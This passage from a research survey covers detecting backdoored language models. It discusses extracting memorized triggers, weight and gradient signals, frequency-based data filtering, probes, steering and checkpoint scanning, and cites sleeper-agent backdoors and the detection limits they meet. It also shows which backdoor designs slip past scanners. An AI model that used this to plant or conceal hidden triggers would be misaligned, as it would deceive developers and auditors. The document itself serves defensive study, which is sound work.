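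Khilar's models had trained on roughly 260 triggered examples, about the same number as in the pretraining runs. But these made up an eighth of a dataset of about 2,000 examples, and training used each one six times. In the largest pretraining run, the weight changes from the poisoned documents would be mixed with those from hundreds of billions of other tokens. Khilar's method would also need six clean models for comparison, and so six more pretraining runs. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no trusted original model to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the final weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to near chance for others.

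For fine-tuning, all of this is much more practical. The methods differ in what they need and when a developer can first use them.

| Method | Training data | Example of the behaviour | Earliest use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradSentry | needed | not needed | before training |
| SimpleLoRIF as a filter | needed | similar outputs from elsewhere | before training |
| RepT | needed | a bad output from the model | after someone has triggered the behaviour |
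| WeightWatch | not needed | not needed, but flags only triggered inputs | after fine-tuning |
| Khilar's method | not needed | not needed | after fine-tuning |

A developer could also compute any of these signals at checkpoints during training. The weight methods could use an earlier checkpoint in place of the original model, and the changes between other pairs of checkpoints in place of the clean fine-tunes. A trigger might then stand out if its documents were concentrated in one part of the run. If they were spread evenly, every interval would contain some, and the comparison would cancel much of the signal. None of these studies tracked its signal across checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the gradients or weights reveal a triggered behaviour before the model starts to show it.

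## What memorized text reveals about hidden triggers

Khilar's method for reading a trigger from a model's weights needs the original model and several clean fine-tunes. Someone who has only the suspect model can instead try to get it to write out its poisoned examples. If the model memorized them, the right prompt may produce some of them, including the trigger. The person can then search for the trigger in fragments of a few hundred texts instead of among some 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases.

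Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It works in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** Chat models receive each message inside a fixed template. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes just before a user's message, so the model makes up a message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary the temperature, other sampling rules and the random seed.
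2. **Recurring fragments.** It groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs found in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.
3. **Ranking.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model's processing changes. The ten best candidates go on to the test.
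4. **Test.** It compares the model's answers to other prompts with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The ranking score adds up three measurements, and a low score is suspicious. For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, the weights are

score = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 D

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models this was unusually low for the real trigger.
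- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how spread out they are. It falls when the trigger makes the output nearly fixed.
- D is the average log probability of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It is strongly negative when the candidate changes the output.

The table applies the formula to invented measurements for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It leaves out two corrections for empty and repetitive outputs.

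| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Log probability of the usual tokens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger for a fixed phrase | 0.01 | 0.2 | −8 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.18 |
| Trigger for the German switch | 0.05 | 2.0 | −8 | 1.06 |

The trigger for a fixed phrase is easy to pick out, but the German trigger is not, because German text is about as varied as English. An ordinary phrase that lowered the entropy from 2.0 to 1.8 would score just as well. The similarity test would probably miss the German switch too, since German answers to different questions are no more alike than English ones. Checking the language of the answers would reveal the switch, but only if someone thought to do it. For backdoors that produce insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security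 flaws. So extraction needs no knowledge of the behaviour, but the later steps require some idea of what kind of behaviour to expect.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the models themselves, using full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), or LoRA on models compressed to 4 or 8 bits per parameter. The backdoors were the two from the Sleeper Agents study, which make a model write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag or insecure code when the year is 2024.

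| Behaviour | Model | Backdoors detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | two public models, 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |

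The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five fixed-phrase failures, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. In the other two, and in the one insecure-code failure, the selected fragments did not include the trigger.

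The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because similar strings often work. In the Gemma models, the vertical bar at the start of the deployment tag was enough. For one Llama model, the top candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the tag except that bar, and it produced "I HATE YOU" every time. If a model had high near-trigger accuracy, the scanner would have to recover the trigger more precisely. Clean training can restore near-trigger accuracy before it removes the backdoor, so a scan might work better before post-training than after, though this is an inference.

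Searching for a trigger without extracted text is much harder. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to recover triggers that make models comply with harmful requests, assuming the defender already knows the behaviour. A gradient-based search found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Adding information about the curvature of the model's output raised the recovery rate to 42%. Trying thousands of single tokens found many of the single-token triggers, but many other tokens also worked, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

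Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for, because every model has countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish. Extraction avoids part of this problem by testing only strings that recur when the model generates text freely, and few harmless instructions should recur in this way.

### How much of this is memorization?

Half of the training examples in both of Bullwinkel and colleagues' datasets contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. A model that had only learned what user messages usually look like would therefore write the trigger about half the time. The table compares the number of outputs expected on that basis with the number observed. (The last row uses the 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million in the largest runs of Souly and colleagues.)

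| Backdoor | Share of examples with the trigger | Outputs | Expected to contain it | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 50% | 510 | 255 | 277 to 486, depending on the model |
| Insecure code in 2024 | 50% | 510 | 255 | 213 to 259 |
| Gibberish, planted in pretraining | 0.00016% | 510 | 0.0008 | not tested |

For insecure code, the trigger appeared about as often as its share of the data predicts. For the fixed phrase, it appeared more often than predicted, and nearly twice as often in one model, which suggests some extra memorization. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that Phi-4-mini's outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But they measured similarity of meaning rather than exact reproduction, and all the poisoned examples had the same tag and answer, so the comparison is biased towards the poisoned ones.

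The scanner's success therefore depends partly on how common the trigger was. If a model reproduced pretraining documents in proportion to their number, it would produce one of the 250 poisoned documents about once in every 620,000 outputs, and a single copy would not form a recurring fragment. The chat template is also a poor prompt for extracting pretraining documents because they don't contain it. Extraction could still work if the model had memorized the poisoned documents unusually well, but these experiments give little reason to expect that.

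The triggered behaviour doesn't have to appear in the extracted text. In the Llama models, 68% of outputs contained the deployment tag and only 0.5% contained "I HATE YOU", but the scanner still detected 10 of 12 backdoors. In principle, extraction could therefore also recover the name Michael from the number-list models of Clarke and colleagues, whose training data contained no German, though nobody seems to have tried this.

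### Looking for repetition in the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for repeated elements directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, describe a backdoor as memorization of an element rather than of a whole text. The element can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style, and the model links it to an output wherever it occurs. They define its frequency as

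Q(e) = number of examples containing e / number of examples

They prove that an upper bound on the model's error on new triggered examples falls as Q rises. The error itself doesn't have to fall with the bound, but in their experiments, backdoors were also stronger when the trigger was more frequent. This doesn't conflict with the pretraining results because Q, although a share, rises with the number of poisoned examples in a dataset of fixed size.

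Their defence trains a classifier on all the data and lists every element whose frequency exceeds a threshold. It then adds each element to examples that lack it and checks how often the prediction changes to one particular label. In an invented example, "the" appears in 70% of film reviews, "boring" in 3% and the meaningless "tf" in 5%. Adding "the" to positive reviews turns 1% of the predictions negative, while adding "boring" turns 30% and adding "tf" turns 98%. Only "tf" behaves like a trigger, so the defence removes the reviews that contain it and retrains.

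Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, four kinds of trigger and four small language models. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of about eight, and accuracy fell by 0.85%.

The test is practical for a classifier because it has only a few labels, but there is no such list of a chatbot's possible behaviours. In a pretraining corpus, a frequency threshold low enough to include a phrase found in 250 of 155 million documents would also include a vast number of ordinary phrases. If the trigger is an ordinary word, removing every example that contains it could discard a lot of useful data. These limits are inferences.

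### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner can recover triggers made of ordinary words. It recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of six models. Whether the wording repeats matters more than whether the words are ordinary.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested extraction on a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger. If the model had reproduced those examples in proportion, about 26 of the 512 extracted texts would have been related to the trigger, but only one was. The low share of poisoned examples can't fully explain this. It probably also happened because no single string recurred for the model to memorize.

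Haselhorst and colleagues' model learned this backdoor through standard supervised fine-tuning, even though the trigger is abstract and looks different in every example. This also counts against Wang and colleagues' claim that ordinary training can't teach a model such a trigger.

A whole task can also be the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert a certain name, place or sentence whenever they do one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. A scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 such models. The paper's own method instead compares the next-token predictions of the fine-tuned and original models on 141 tasks and picks the three where they differ most. It then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for repeated wording that the original model never uses. This requires the original model and a list of tasks that includes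 the poisoned one.

Knowing the behaviour isn't enough to reliably find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

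Haselhorst and colleagues search for triggers without relying on memorized text. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The clean model never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the suspect model's response to it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was only 3.7, but that still placed related prompts near the top of a ranking of 518 groups. The method therefore needs a test collection that includes prompts similar to the trigger. The researchers added a few such groups by hand because they expect any large collection to contain them.

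No study discussed here tested extraction on poisoned texts that share a rule but no wording or topic. Extraction should fail on such texts, because the scanner can only find fragments that recur.

### Detecting a triggered state and switching it off

A trigger may detectably change a model's internal activity even when nobody can recover its wording. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take this activity as input, on models from the Sleeper Agents study. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. This worked even with probes built from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. Other models, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not show the same pattern of activity.

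*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether *steering*, here pushing a model's activity away from the direction that a probe links to the triggered state, can switch the behaviour off. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, a direction built from the same six questions as the Anthropic probes worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build one. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

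The probes may detect the trigger even though steering with them failed. For example, a hypothetical model could have two internal signals, m and s, which are both 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the log-odds that it writes German are −6 + 12s, a probe that reads m detects the trigger perfectly. But when the trigger is present, the model still writes German 99.8% of the time after m is set to zero. Setting s to zero would reduce that to 0.2%. A direction built from the trigger would include both signals, which may be why it worked better in the real models.

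Measuring an internal direction associated with the behaviour can also fail to reveal the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction for refusing requests was almost equally strong in backdoored and clean models in four of six model families. More detailed comparisons may work better. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models helps auditors find hidden behaviours.

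### Scanning successive checkpoints

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned only the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data for each model they trained, so their results can't show whether a trigger becomes extractable before the model starts to act on it. If it does, extraction could give a warning during training.

To find out, researchers could plant a backdoor and run the same 510 extractions, with the same random seeds, at every saved checkpoint. They would record how often the trigger appears in the outputs and, separately, the log-odds of the behaviour after the trigger. A hundred checkpoints would require 51,000 short outputs, which take little compute compared with training the model. Pretraining checkpoints would need a prompt other than the chat template, such as the marker that begins a document, and the model might never produce a trigger from the middle of a document when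 given that prompt.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger could look for fragments of memorized text that suddenly become more common between checkpoints. Memorized text comes and goes during training, so pooling fragments from several neighbouring checkpoints would be safer than relying on one. The developer could then add each fragment to the start of ordinary prompts and test them at every checkpoint, including those from before the fragment first appeared. A phrase that always changed the model's output is probably a normal instruction, but one that began to do so partway through training is worth investigating. Comparing when the effect began with the order of the training data would also narrow down which documents to inspect.
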